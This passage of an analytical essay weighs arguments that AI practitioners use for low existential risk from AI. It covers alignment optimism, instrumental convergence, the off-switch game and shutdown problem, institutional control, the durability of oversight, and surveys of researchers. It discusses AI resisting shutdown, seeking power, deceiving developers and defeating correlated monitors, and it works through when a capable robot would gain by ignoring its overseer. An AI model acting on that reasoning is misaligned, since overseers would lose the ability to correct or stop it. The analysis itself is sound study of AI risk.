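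In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne cite newer experiments in which leading models deceived their developers. These are more relevant than the spreadsheet because they involve current training methods and the kind of behavior that would undermine control.

Some of the people who do this training have become more hopeful. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in early 2026 that alignment was not solved but increasingly looked solvable. He has long favored a plan for researchers to align an AI system about as capable as they are, and then have it do most of the work of aligning its successors. The researchers would never have to align a vastly superhuman system themselves.

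His colleague Evan Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment Remains a Hard, Unsolved Problem*, agrees that current models are mostly well aligned but thinks researchers have not yet faced the hard parts of the problem. People can still judge most of what today's models do, but this will become harder as future models surpass human abilities. Hubinger also worries about training AI systems to pursue goals over long periods, since this may favor systems that seek power.

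The two men work at the same company, have much the same evidence, and largely agree about present models, but they disagree about how far success with those models carries over to later ones. Leike's plan needs each generation of AI to align the next one reliably. If each of these handovers has a 99% chance of success, the chance that ten in a row succeed is about 90%. If each has a 95% chance, it is about 60%. The plan is much safer if people can detect a failed handover and try again, but that again depends on whether they can judge the work of systems more capable than themselves.

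### Tools without drives

The third argument is that AI systems would not want to escape control. Humans compete for dominance because evolution gave us drives that helped our ancestors survive in groups. AI did not evolve that way, so LeCun calls the fear of robots taking over "a mistaken projection of human nature on machines". He adds that even among humans, intelligence is not correlated with a desire to dominate. According to tportal, he expects our relationship with smarter AI to resemble a political or business leader's relationship with more intelligent staff.

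K. Eric Drexler, an engineer, gives the most developed version of this view in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He imagines advanced AI as a large collection of services, each of which does a bounded task and then stops. One service might design a computer chip while another tests the design and a third translates the manual. Together they could do everything a superintelligent agent could, but none would need a long-term goal or any concern for its own survival. If a service did something harmful, people would switch it off.

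The standard objection is instrumental convergence, the idea that most goals give a system a reason to keep running and to gain resources. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom developed it, and Stuart Russell illustrates it with a robot whose only aim is to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent this, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct. Money, computing power and influence help with almost any goal, so a system has a reason to seek them too. LeCun's point about the desire to dominate doesn't address this objection, because the robot would resist shutdown in order to fetch the coffee.

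LeCun gave a better answer in a public exchange with Russell in 2019. He argued that the robot has no reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee, and that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal with no safeguards. Bounded tasks reduce the problem, but running a company or a research program is hard to bound this way.

#### How strong is instrumental convergence?

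Svarc accepts that AI systems might seek some power but argues that this is far from showing that they would destroy humanity. A father needs some resources to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that more power is always in his interest. AI systems may likewise have many goals, such as deferring to people or avoiding violence, that outweigh the benefits of more power. Anyone who predicts catastrophe has to show that, for a wide range of goals, a system's best option is to pursue power even if this destroys humanity.

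The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has used decision theory to examine the argument. Cappelen and colleagues concede that, according to his results, some traditional versions may fail if we assume we know nothing about an AI system's goals. They also cite the philosopher Christian Tarsney, who finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals but thinks it may predict little about behavior in general. He thinks it predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. That exception matters a great deal here because controllability optimists make claims about systems that have already crossed the danger threshold.

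Cappelen and colleagues try to strengthen the argument by considering how people might treat AI. If developers keep destroying systems, replacing them with better ones and frustrating their goals, those systems have more reason to seek power. The risk then depends on three probabilities: that a system seeks power and self-preservation, that people treat it very badly, and that catastrophe follows if both happen. The product of three uncertain probabilities could easily be small, but Cappelen and colleagues claim only that this lowers the chance of successful alignment by a few percentage points. Even that would matter to an optimist who puts the conditional risk at 1.25%.

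#### The off-switch problem

An off switch is only reassuring if the AI lets people use it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) models a robot that wants to benefit a person but isn't sure what would benefit her. The robot can carry out its plan immediately, switch itself off, or wait and let her decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that its plan is worth +10 to her and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. If she always judges correctly, its options have these expected values:

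- Act immediately: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- Switch itself off: 0
- Wait for her decision: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot does best to wait for the person's decision, since she will stop the plan in exactly the cases where it would hurt her. A machine that is uncertain about what people want therefore has a reason to accept an off switch.

This result depends on how reliable the robot thinks she is. If she judges wrongly 40% of the time, waiting is worth only 2, the same as acting immediately, and if she is any less reliable, the robot does better by ignoring her. If the robot is 99% sure that its plan is good, it should ignore her if her error rate exceeds 1%. When a good plan would gain as much as a bad one would lose, the robot should defer only if it thinks she is less likely to be wrong than it is. A system much more capable than people might reasonably doubt this. The model also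 assumes that the robot is trying to benefit her, so it can't show that a robot with the wrong goals would accept being switched off.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) proves in *The Shutdown Problem* that agents satisfying some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when they must sacrifice something to do so. To avoid this result by dropping one of the conditions, Thornley has proposed training agents that have no preference between a shorter and a longer operating life, so they would have no reason to make sacrifices for either. This shows that resistance to shutdown isn't inevitable, though developers would have to give an AI system these unusual preferences and make sure they persisted.

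The tool argument is sound for the many AI systems that are tools. But people often want an assistant that can carry out a long project without supervision. Cappelen and colleagues expect companies to want AI workers that pursue the company's success over the long term, often at the expense of its competitors. LeCun's own systems would also pursue objectives. Drexler could reply that developers can combine bounded services to carry out long projects. Safety would then depend on developers choosing to build AI that way, and they might stop if agents proved more profitable.

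### Control by institutions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, rely mainly on slow adoption, limits on what AI may do, and resilience when something goes wrong, and less on what happens inside an AI system. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society, but over decades and under human control.

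Adoption is slow because once a method exists, companies still have to turn it into products, and users have to reorganize their work around them. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric power because they had to change their layout and how they organized labor. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes can do serious harm, as in medicine, because regulation and liability make organizations careful. Slow adoption gives people time to notice problems.

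Limits on what AI may do depend on the difference between capability and power. An AI system could be brilliant at finance and still have no authority to move money. Organizations can give a system only the access it needs for its task, monitor its behavior, and install circuit breakers that stop it when something unusual happens. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore find the paperclip story implausible, because it requires someone to give enormous power to a system that hasn't proved reliable in smaller matters.

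Resilience means that society can absorb a failure and recover. It includes better defenses against cyberattacks, and many independent organizations that understand AI well enough to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer this to restricting powerful AI to a few companies, which they think would create single points of failure.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is probably the best one for someone who doubts that alignment will work, since it doesn't require AI systems to have good goals. But it includes some capability skepticism, because they doubt that AI will vastly outperform people with their own AI tools at most real-world tasks. If they are right, the danger threshold is very high, but otherwise an AI system might find ways around its restrictions that its supervisors never considered.

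Slow adoption also protects people only from AI that has to be widely adopted before it becomes dangerous. A developer can give a new system extensive access inside its own company long before any hospital buys it, without involving an outside regulator. Competition may push the developer to do this early. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that carelessness can be bad for business. Waymo, for example, has outlasted Uber and Cruise, whose self-driving programs suffered badly after serious accidents. But those accidents were visible and limited, so customers and regulators could punish the companies responsible. They could not do this after a catastrophe, and they might not know about near misses inside a laboratory.

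Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, describes a danger that could build up even if every organization deployed AI carefully. She distinguishes decisive risks, in which someone with central control triggers a disaster, from accumulative ones, in which many connected systems gradually become fragile until a shock brings them down. Her example of an accumulative risk is a financial crisis. Banks reduced their cash reserves for decades before the 2008 crisis, but a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so there were few failures that might have prompted stricter rules.

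As companies, governments and armies come to depend on AI, it could create similar fragility. Vredenburgh adds that each decision to deploy another system may look fine by itself, because it brings a clear benefit and almost no extra risk, even if the whole series would look reckless. Reviewers who carefully assess each product could therefore approve every step toward disaster. She proposes monitoring the whole system and testing how it copes with shocks, as central banks now do with stress tests. Narayanan and Kapoor could readily accept this as a form of resilience, but it requires institutions that look beyond individual companies and products.

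### Whether oversight can last

Even if people can control the first dangerous AI systems, they will also have to control later ones. Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that oversight will last. The first, which they call "bottlenecking", is that every safety technique depends on something fallible. A human supervisor may miss a warning sign, a shutdown switch may break, or a programmer may have made a mistake in the monitoring software.

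The second reason is the "perfection barrier". Small risks accumulate over time, and more powerful systems can do more damage, so oversight has to be almost perfect. *AI Safety* (2024), an earlier paper by Cappelen, Hawthorne and Josh Dever, adds that oversight gets harder to improve as it nears perfection. Keeping AI safe takes precise, targeted interventions, while a simple, untargeted action can do great harm.

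An optimist may hope that AI will solve this problem, since more capable systems should also be better at safety research. Cappelen and colleagues reply that even if AI improves safety as much as it increases danger on average, the two won't advance in step, a problem they call "equilibrium fluctuation". Sometimes a system will gain an ability before anyone has a safeguard for it, and if this happens often enough, it is likely to end in disaster at least once.

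They also think that success would encourage developers to take more risks. If a powerful AI system proved safe, developers would build a stronger one and be tempted to give up a little control for a large gain in power. Regulation could change this behavior, but the prediction seems plausible for companies competing with each other.

Fallible bottlenecks are worrying mainly when the same cause can defeat several of them. Two independent monitors that each miss 1% of dangerous actions together miss only one in 10,000, but this doesn't hold if they fail for the same reason. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, gives a likely example. The best way to oversee powerful AI may be to use other AI, which only works if the overseers are aligned, so a failure of alignment would also defeat the oversight.

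Grossi starts from the 6.25% estimate, in which each of the four layers has a 50% chance of holding. He then supposes that half of the chance of successful oversight comes from methods that need aligned AI. Once alignment has failed, oversight has only a 25% chance of working, so the risk is:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 ≈ 9.4%

Grossi's warning is a good one, but it doesn't show that the original method was wrong. The oversight figure was already conditional on alignment having failed, so someone who estimated it properly would have accounted for his point. He also treats alignment as all or nothing, but if only some AI systems are aligned, those can still help.

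Dung argued that rival AI systems might keep one another in check. In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues mention research on scalable oversight, in which people use weaker AI systems they trust to supervise stronger ones. They also offer a simple model in which humanity has a 50% chance of survival if all powerful AI systems share the same goals and have a 50% chance of being aligned. If there are many systems and half are aligned, the two sides might bargain, and humanity would survive with about half of the resources.

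That would be much better, but they give three reasons why it might not happen. The systems might fight instead of bargaining, the misaligned ones might find it easy to destroy humanity despite opposition, or alignment might make a system less capable, which would leave the aligned side with less bargaining power. None of these reasons shows that rivalry would fail, and how much protection it offers is an open question.

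### A few decades or a few thousand years

Cappelen and colleagues consider a period of a few thousand years, and much of the force of their objection to oversight comes from this choice. If oversight has the same small chance of failing catastrophically each year, the total risk depends heavily on the number of years:

| Chance of failure each year | Risk over 60 years | Risk over 3,000 years |
|---|---|---|
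| 1% | 45% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 5.8% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 0.6% | 26% |

Oversight that fails once in a thousand years on average would probably last until the end of this century, though it would very likely fail within three thousand years. So a practitioner who expects low risk by 2100 can accept almost everything that Cappelen and colleagues say about the long run. Svarc pointed out that countries often have conflicting goals without destroying each other. Cappelen and colleagues reply partly that countries might well cause an extinction-level disaster over thousands of years, which does little to show that AI would do so by 2100. They also make an argument that applies over any period, which is that countries deter one another because their powers are comparable, whereas people might be unable to deter a far more powerful AI.

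Disaster is not inevitable, even over thousands of years, if safety keeps improving. If the annual risk starts at 0.1% and halves every ten years, the total risk never exceeds about 1.5%. Equilibrium fluctuation is meant to rule out such a steady decline, and it probably does rule out a perfectly smooth one. But the total risk approaches certainty only if dangerous periods keep recurring without becoming much rarer or milder. Cappelen and colleagues give reasons to expect fluctuation, but not to expect it to stay as strong for thousands of years.

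They say that their challenges also apply to shorter periods, which is partly true. AI could go through several large jumps in capability within a few years, and each might make the existing safeguards inadequate. The risk would then depend on the number of jumps, and a decade of rapid progress might contain more of them than a century of slow progress. Correlated failures don't need a long time either, since it would be enough for a single misaligned system to defeat every monitor at once.

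A short horizon therefore makes the optimist's position defensible, though it still requires a lot of confidence. If dangerous AI arrives in 2040, the chance of catastrophe must average about one in 4,800 per year to keep the conditional risk at 1.25% until 2100. Cappelen and colleagues calculate that someone who sees a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI needs to be at least 75% confident in alignment or oversight to keep the overall risk below 5%. If the chance of such AI is 80%, as the optimist believes, the required confidence rises to about 94%, and to 98.75% for an overall risk of 1%.

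## Which of the two reasons practitioners hold

Surveys of AI researchers usually ask how likely a catastrophe is or when AI will reach some milestone, and seldom ask why respondents gave those answers. Severin Field came closer to the reasons in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) by asking 111 people with machine-learning experience how strongly they agreed with nine statements, several of which express capability skepticism or controllability optimism.

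The statements came from interviews in 2022, in which Vael Gates presented around 100 AI experts with the standard arguments for existential risk from AI and asked what they thought. Field transcribed 42 of these interviews, had a language model extract the main objections, and reworded the top nine as statements. So researchers were already giving both kinds of reason in 2022, though the list doesn't show how many gave each.

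Field defined AGI as AI that is "better at STEM research than the best human scientists" and may also have other advanced capabilities. A system that met this high bar might well be past the danger threshold. The table gives the share who agreed with each statement and the average answer in three groups, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
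|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
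| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Neither reason had majority support. The statement about distance had slightly more support than the two about control, but with around 100 respondents, each percentage has a margin of error of roughly ten points, so the survey can't show which reason is more popular. Academics leaned toward distance and people in industry toward the idea that AI will be a tool, but these differences are small too.

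The statement about distance mixes a forecast with a judgment about what deserves worry, so someone who expects AGI in thirty years could agree with it while someone who expects it in eighty disagrees. This makes it a poor measure of timelines, but a fairly good one of whether people treat distance as a reason to relax. The two statements about control are narrower than controllability optimism. A practitioner who relied on training methods or on institutions could reject both and still expect people to stay in control, so 37% and 35% may well underestimate how many practitioners hold that view.

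The sample has other weaknesses. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% replied. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship in Cambridge where Field was working. Their averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered these questions. Field also notes that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. If so, both reasons for a low estimate are more common among practitioners than in this sample.

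### How often the two grounds go together

Field finds that the answers form two clusters. They differ mainly in whether people expect AI to stay under control. People with the "AI as a controllable tool" view tend to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can turn them off, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. They also tend to want AGI sooner. People with the "AI as an uncontrollable agent" view expect AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and think researchers should worry about catastrophe.

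The belief that AGI is too far away is not part of either cluster. Field's diagram links two beliefs only if their correlation is at least 0.25. In the appendix, that belief has a correlation of 0.22 with the belief that AIs will be tools, and 0.23 with the belief that we can always turn them off. Field's description of the belief about distance as highly correlated with other beliefs is too strong for these two, because squaring the correlations shows that each accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers about distance.

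We can use this to estimate roughly how many people hold both grounds. If the beliefs about distance and the off switch were unrelated, about 15% of respondents would agree with both (0.42 × 0.35). A correlation of 0.23 raises that to around 20%. On that estimate:

- about 20% accept both grounds;
- about 22% accept only distance;
- about 15% accept only the off switch;
- about 43% accept neither.

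These figures are approximate, because the correlation comes from the five-point scale and the calculation treats each answer as either agreeing or not. They also leave out other kinds of controllability optimism. Even so, knowing that a practitioner dismissed AI risk as remote would not help much in predicting whether she also trusted the off switch.

Some of the written answers fit this pattern. Asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one respondent wrote, "The current approach does not lead to general AI at all!" Another gave both reasons, writing that language models lack the reasoning ability to produce new knowledge and have no motivations or objectives of their own.

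### Unfamiliarity with safety research

Many respondents knew little about research on controlling AI. A third had at most heard of the alignment problem. That share was 58% for scalable oversight, which covers ways to supervise AI systems more capable than people, and 63% for instrumental convergence. Field's abstract says that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the body of the paper, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

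People who knew these ideas were less likely to believe that we can control AI. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others. Of those familiar with instrumental convergence, 29% thought that future AIs would be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some skepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

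The evidence for that is thin, though it may be true. The group familiar with scalable oversight had at most about 26 members, so 15% of it is three or four people. If it included seven safety researchers who all distrusted the off switch, the figure for everyone else in the group would be a little over 20%. Worry about AI could also be the cause of the familiarity, because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about AI safety. Respondents also had gaps in their knowledge outside safety. For example, 41% had at most heard of Markov random fields, a standard statistical tool in machine learning.

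Field also ran an experiment in which respondents rated the statements before and after reading a short passage. Three of the passages warned about powerful technology, including one by Stuart Russell on alignment, while a fourth was an ordinary news article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Respondents' ratings hardly changed, and Field found no statistically significant effect. If they had simply never met the arguments, we might expect Russell's passage to have changed their ratings more, although a five-minute reading can't replace knowledge of a subject. According to Field, Gates's interviews suggest that style matters too, since machine-learning researchers preferred technical writing by their peers to philosophical writing.

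Agreement that AGI is too far away, by contrast, was not significantly correlated with familiarity with alignment (−0.09) or instrumental convergence (−0.14), but it was correlated with familiarity with Markov random fields (0.28). So respondents who trusted the off switch tended to be less familiar with safety research, while those who thought AGI was too far away tended to be more familiar with at least one part of conventional machine learning. But Field calculated many correlations, and a few would be this large by chance.

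### What researchers expect if human-level AI exists

Another way to separate the two reasons is to ask people to assume that AI will arrive, as the research group AI Impacts has done in its surveys of AI researchers since 2016. Respondents assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, then divide 100% probability among possible outcomes for humanity, the worst of which is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Their answers are therefore rough estimates of conditional risk.

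According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median answer was 5% in both 2016 and 2023. For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts contacted around 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 (15%) replied.

A conditional risk of 5% suggests some confidence in control, but it is four times the optimist's 1.25% in the earlier example. It also doesn't measure confidence in control alone, because "extremely bad" could include a war fought with AI or a terrorist attack. AI Impacts acknowledges that it doesn't know exactly which outcomes respondents had in mind.

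The same respondents also answered a question that did not assume arrival. AI Impacts randomly gave each of them one of three versions:

- the chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment";
- the chance that this happens because humans can't control advanced AI;
- the chance that AI advances cause it within the next 100 years.

Each version had a median of 5% or 10%, so the typical answer was no lower when people were free to doubt that such AI would ever be built. Someone who relied mainly on capability skepticism should give a much lower figure for the next 100 years than for a world in which the AI definitely exists, as the skeptic in the earlier example did with 1% and 50%. But a large minority could answer this way without affecting the median, so comparing each person's two answers would be a better test.

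Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined an invitation to take the 2023 survey after reading the questions. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that some questions told respondents to assume that someone will eventually build a machine able to outperform humans at every task, which not every AI researcher accepts. He argues that with that assumption, almost any answer could support alarming conclusions.

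Dietterich is right that people could misuse the result. If the 5% came from this question, a headline saying that researchers see a 5% chance of extinction would be misleading, because it leaves out the assumption that the machine exists. But that assumption makes the question useful for separating the two reasons. A capability skeptic can answer it without conceding that the machine will ever exist, just as an engineer who expects a dam to hold can say what would happen if it failed.

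A more serious problem is that other capability skeptics, like him, may have declined because they rejected the assumption, which would leave one of the two groups we want to compare underrepresented. AI Impacts has some evidence that this was rare. Its invitation didn't mention risk, only about 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, and 95% of those who answered at least one reached the final page. But this evidence covers only people who opened the survey. AI Impacts also mentions a poll of twelve people who declined the 2024 survey, two of whom gave objections to this kind of research among their reasons.

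Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that it didn't specify how extinction would happen, what the AI would be able to do, or when. This is a fair criticism of using the 5% figure to infer people's reasons, since one person could answer 5% because they trust alignment and another because they think humans are hard to kill. Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, replies that it is still worth knowing whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern.

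### What worries researchers most

A team at University College London (UCL) asked over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries a more open question: "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the team classified 3,718 answers by hand. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk accounted for 3.4% of answers, and alignment and control for another 4.0%. Adding the answers classified under advanced AI, safety and human disempowerment brings the total to at most 12%.

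These answers support Karanam's conclusion that researchers are mostly not preoccupied with extinction, but they don't show that researchers think extinction is unlikely. Someone who sees a 5% chance of extinction and a near certainty of mass misinformation could reasonably name misinformation as her main worry. The UCL result is therefore compatible with AI Impacts' median of 5%, even though the two surveys seem to conflict.

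Some answers suggest why respondents weren't worried about extinction. One respondent complained that people fail to recognize that current AI "is not intelligent" and is just statistical methods, which sounds like capability skepticism. Another said that nothing worried him because AI is "just a software", which is closer to the view of AI as a tool. A third said he feared what people would do with "stupid" AI, not a rogue superintelligence, but either reason, or neither, could explain this. More respondents named hype (5.1%) than existential risk, though a person can find hype annoying without having any view about AI in 2060.

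AI Impacts criticizes a 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which appears to be the same survey, for its 4% response rate and for apparently excluding a fifth of the completed questionnaires. A low response rate matters less for a list of worries than for a precise median, but it is a reason not to read much into the difference between 3.4% and 5.1%.

### Skeptics who expect powerful AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 exercise recorded people's reasons in much more detail. Its less worried group consisted mostly of superforecasters, not practitioners, but it shows how the two reasons can combine in people who have thought hard about the question. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call this group the skeptics in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, although its members were skeptical only about the catastrophe. Their median forecasts were 90% for powerful AI arriving by 2100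 and 0.12% for the catastrophe.

The exercise lasted eight weeks. The skeptics put in a median of 80 hours and the concerned group 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side in which the two were asked to summarize each other's views. By the end, each group could state the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they still disagreed.

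The skeptics gave both reasons, and sometimes the same person gave both. One of them, under the alias James, said that AGI "is much harder than experts think, and will take longer". He also said that experts underestimate the guardrails people will put in place, including ones that are very good but not perfect. On a call, he said that AGI would take longer to arrive than people expect, then take time to become misaligned, and then need a long time to kill everyone. He saw each step as a further reason to expect no catastrophe by 2100.

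The skeptics also had mixed reasons for thinking that AI would not displace humans as the main force in the world until 2450. They cited AI's physical limits and the long tail of tasks that would still need people, but they also suggested that people might build powerful AI and then not use it widely, because of the cost or a collective decision. That would imply neither that AI is hard to build nor that people could control it if they deployed it. The median skeptic gave this outcome a 20.4% chance by 2100, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

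Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a wider set of severe outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the human population and a collapse in well-being. Some of these outcomes could result from misuse.

| Period | Skeptics' median | Concerned group's median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| None of these outcomes by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

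The two groups are much closer over a thousand years than over one century, which suggests that they disagree partly about timing. But a belief that the danger is merely delayed doesn't seem to explain the skeptics' figures, which work out at about 0.10 percentage points a year before 2100, 0.12 in the following century and 0.02 after that. If the skeptics thought that AI would be harmless until it became dominant around 2450, we would expect the annual figure to rise sharply in the last period, but it falls. They seem to have expected a fairly steady risk of serious harm for two centuries, with literal extinction a very small part of it.

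#### Which questions would change their minds

The exercise mainly aimed to find cruxes, questions whose answers would change a participant's estimate of the risk or narrow the gap between the two sides. Nearly all the questions had a deadline of 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues scored each question by how far its answer would move a participant's forecast, taking into account how likely the participant thought each answer was. A question about a shocking event would score low if the participant considered the event almost impossible.

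Many questions about AI capability were weak cruxes, especially for the skeptics. They gave a question about AI coding a 70% chance of resolving yes, slightly more than the concerned group's 65%, but the median skeptic would put the risk at 0.12% whatever the answer. They gave AI a 20% chance of solving novel mathematics problems, compared with the concerned group's 10%, but again expected the answer to make almost no difference to their risk estimates. For six questions, the median member of each group expected the answer to make no difference. One was whether AI would write at least five academic review articles in reputable journals and five top-ten apps by itself, and another was whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year.

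The skeptics cared more about what AI would do and whether anyone could use it to kill. Their median risk estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1% if an AI system autonomously influenced a democratic election, and to 0.75% if a panel of superforecasters became more than 90% sure that a technology capable of causing human extinction would exist by 2100. They would also pay attention if developers had to shut down an expensive AI system because it was seeking power. This suggests that they weren't relying on AI being bad at coding or mathematics, and that they doubted later steps in the chain of events. Timing still mattered somewhat, since a collapse in AI investment would halve their estimate.

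The strongest crux for bringing the two groups closer was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organization would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Such a finding would raise the median skeptic's risk estimate tenfold, to 1%. But the median skeptic gave it only a 1% chance, compared with 25% in the concerned group, so most of the expected narrowing would come from the concerned group lowering its estimates if no such finding came. Resolving the question would close only about 5% of the gap for a typical pair of opponents.

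Each side gave the most weight to the opinions of people it already trusted. The concerned group's best question with a 2030 deadline was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their own estimates of the risk. If they did, the concerned group's median would fall from 25% to 6%, but seven of the nine skeptics who answered would not change their estimates. The skeptics' best question was whether the typical superforecaster would come to put the chance of extinction at 5% or more. This could be sensible on both sides, since a trusted colleague who changes her mind has probably learned something. But it also means that some of each side's confidence comes from other people, which makes it harder to tell which reason an individual relies on.

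Forecasts of economic growth show why it is useful to separate the arrival of powerful AI from its control. The median skeptic gave a 2% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2070, and the median concerned participant gave 43%. Ten participants said such growth would raise the risk of existential catastrophe, eight said it would lower it, and four saw no effect. Growth that fast would be evidence that powerful AI had arrived, which would raise the probability of arrival, but also that people had controlled it well enough to profit from it, which would lower the risk conditional on arrival. Two people could therefore agree about the growth and revise their overall risk estimates in opposite directions.

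### Where well-known figures stand

We can roughly place some individuals by their public statements. LeCun holds both reasons, Marcus mainly capability skepticism, and Belrose and Pope controllability optimism. The table also includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of deep learning who, according to Field, argue that intelligent machines could endanger civilization.

| | Expects people to keep control | Doubts it, or doesn't rely on it |
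|---|---|---|
| **Relies on AI's limits or distance** | Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng | Gary Marcus (mainly) |
| **Doesn't rely on them** | Nora Belrose, Quintin Pope | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio |

Ng most clearly holds both reasons, since his long timeline and his comparison with aircraft are separate arguments. LeCun's place in the table depends on what counts as capability skepticism, because he doubts language models but trusts guardrails in the systems he expects to replace them.

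Marcus is in the top right because his best-known arguments are about what language models can't do, and they don't imply that a more capable successor would be safe. Belrose and Pope are in the opposite position, since their low estimate of risk doesn't depend on AI remaining weak.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't fit neatly into any one cell, because their confidence in institutions rests partly on doubts about AI's capabilities. Many less famous practitioners may be just as hard to place, since most of them have probably thought less about the reasons for their views than people who argue about AI in public.

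### Practitioners who may hold neither view

Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that most people in the field have firm grounds for expecting low risk. In *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, he grants that some hold confident beliefs that imply things will go well, but he attributes the field's inaction more to a vague sense that "the default is everything going well" and that nothing needs to change until the evidence is overwhelming. He thinks practitioners most often either have not thought much about the question, or see reasons for both worry and calm and end up moderately concerned.

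Bensinger's main evidence is a mismatch between what researchers report and how they behave. In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI's long-term effect would be extremely bad. Bensinger sees nothing like that level of concern in what machine-learning researchers say publicly. He suggests that they are waiting for a clear alarm that may never come, treating AGI as another familiar system, and thinking about extinction in the abstract. He himself believes disaster is very likely, so he has a motive to see complacency where others see reasonable doubt, but the mismatch still needs an explanation.

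A commenter on the essay argues instead that the survey answers mean very little. On this view, most machine-learning researchers have no settled probability of an AI catastrophe. They will write down a number if asked, but they distrust long abstract arguments so much that they don't seriously consider extinction. The commenter also points to the survey's response rate of about 17%.

Other results support parts of both accounts. Among AI Impacts respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median estimate of the risk was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. This is good evidence against the charge that committed worriers inflated the result. But the option "very little" came with the example "I can't remember thinking about this", and people who can't remember thinking about the subject probably didn't base their estimates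 on a developed view of either the arrival or the control of such machines.

The numbers can also depend heavily on how the question is asked. AI Impacts describes an experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues in which some people saw examples of very unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before giving their answers in the form "1 in X". They estimated a chance of extinction nearly a million times lower than people who answered the usual way. AI Impacts replies that, as far as it knows, researchers have seen this effect only once, and that someone who really meant 0.0001% would be more likely to enter 0% or 1% than 5%. This is a reasonable defense of the median, but people probably don't hold a belief firmly if it can vary this much with the wording of a question.

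Field's results support the same conclusion. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% agreed both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that people overstate those risks (77% + 43% − 100%). These opinions are compatible, but together they seem closer to Bensinger's moderate, unresolved concern than to a confident forecast. By the rough estimate above, about 43% of respondents accepted neither distance nor the off switch as a reason for calm. Some of them were worried, and others may have trusted a kind of control that Field didn't ask about, so this figure doesn't measure how many people expected low risk without a reason.

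Bensinger's account fits the Forecasting Research Institute's skeptics less well. They too began with something like a default, since they tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly and to discount arguments with many theoretical steps. But they still held this view after about 80 hours of reading and debate, so they can't have held it only because they hadn't thought about the question. Their reason also differs from capability skepticism and controllability optimism, because someone who expects the world to change slowly would doubt a prediction of sudden extinction from almost any cause.

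## What technical expertise can show about when dangerous AI arrives

Skill at building AI systems doesn't guarantee skill at predicting when dangerous ones will arrive. A surgeon may operate superbly and still be poor at predicting how surgery will change by 2050. Before relying on a practitioner's forecast that dangerous AI is decades away, we need to know which of his judgments his experience has trained.

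### How experience produces good judgment

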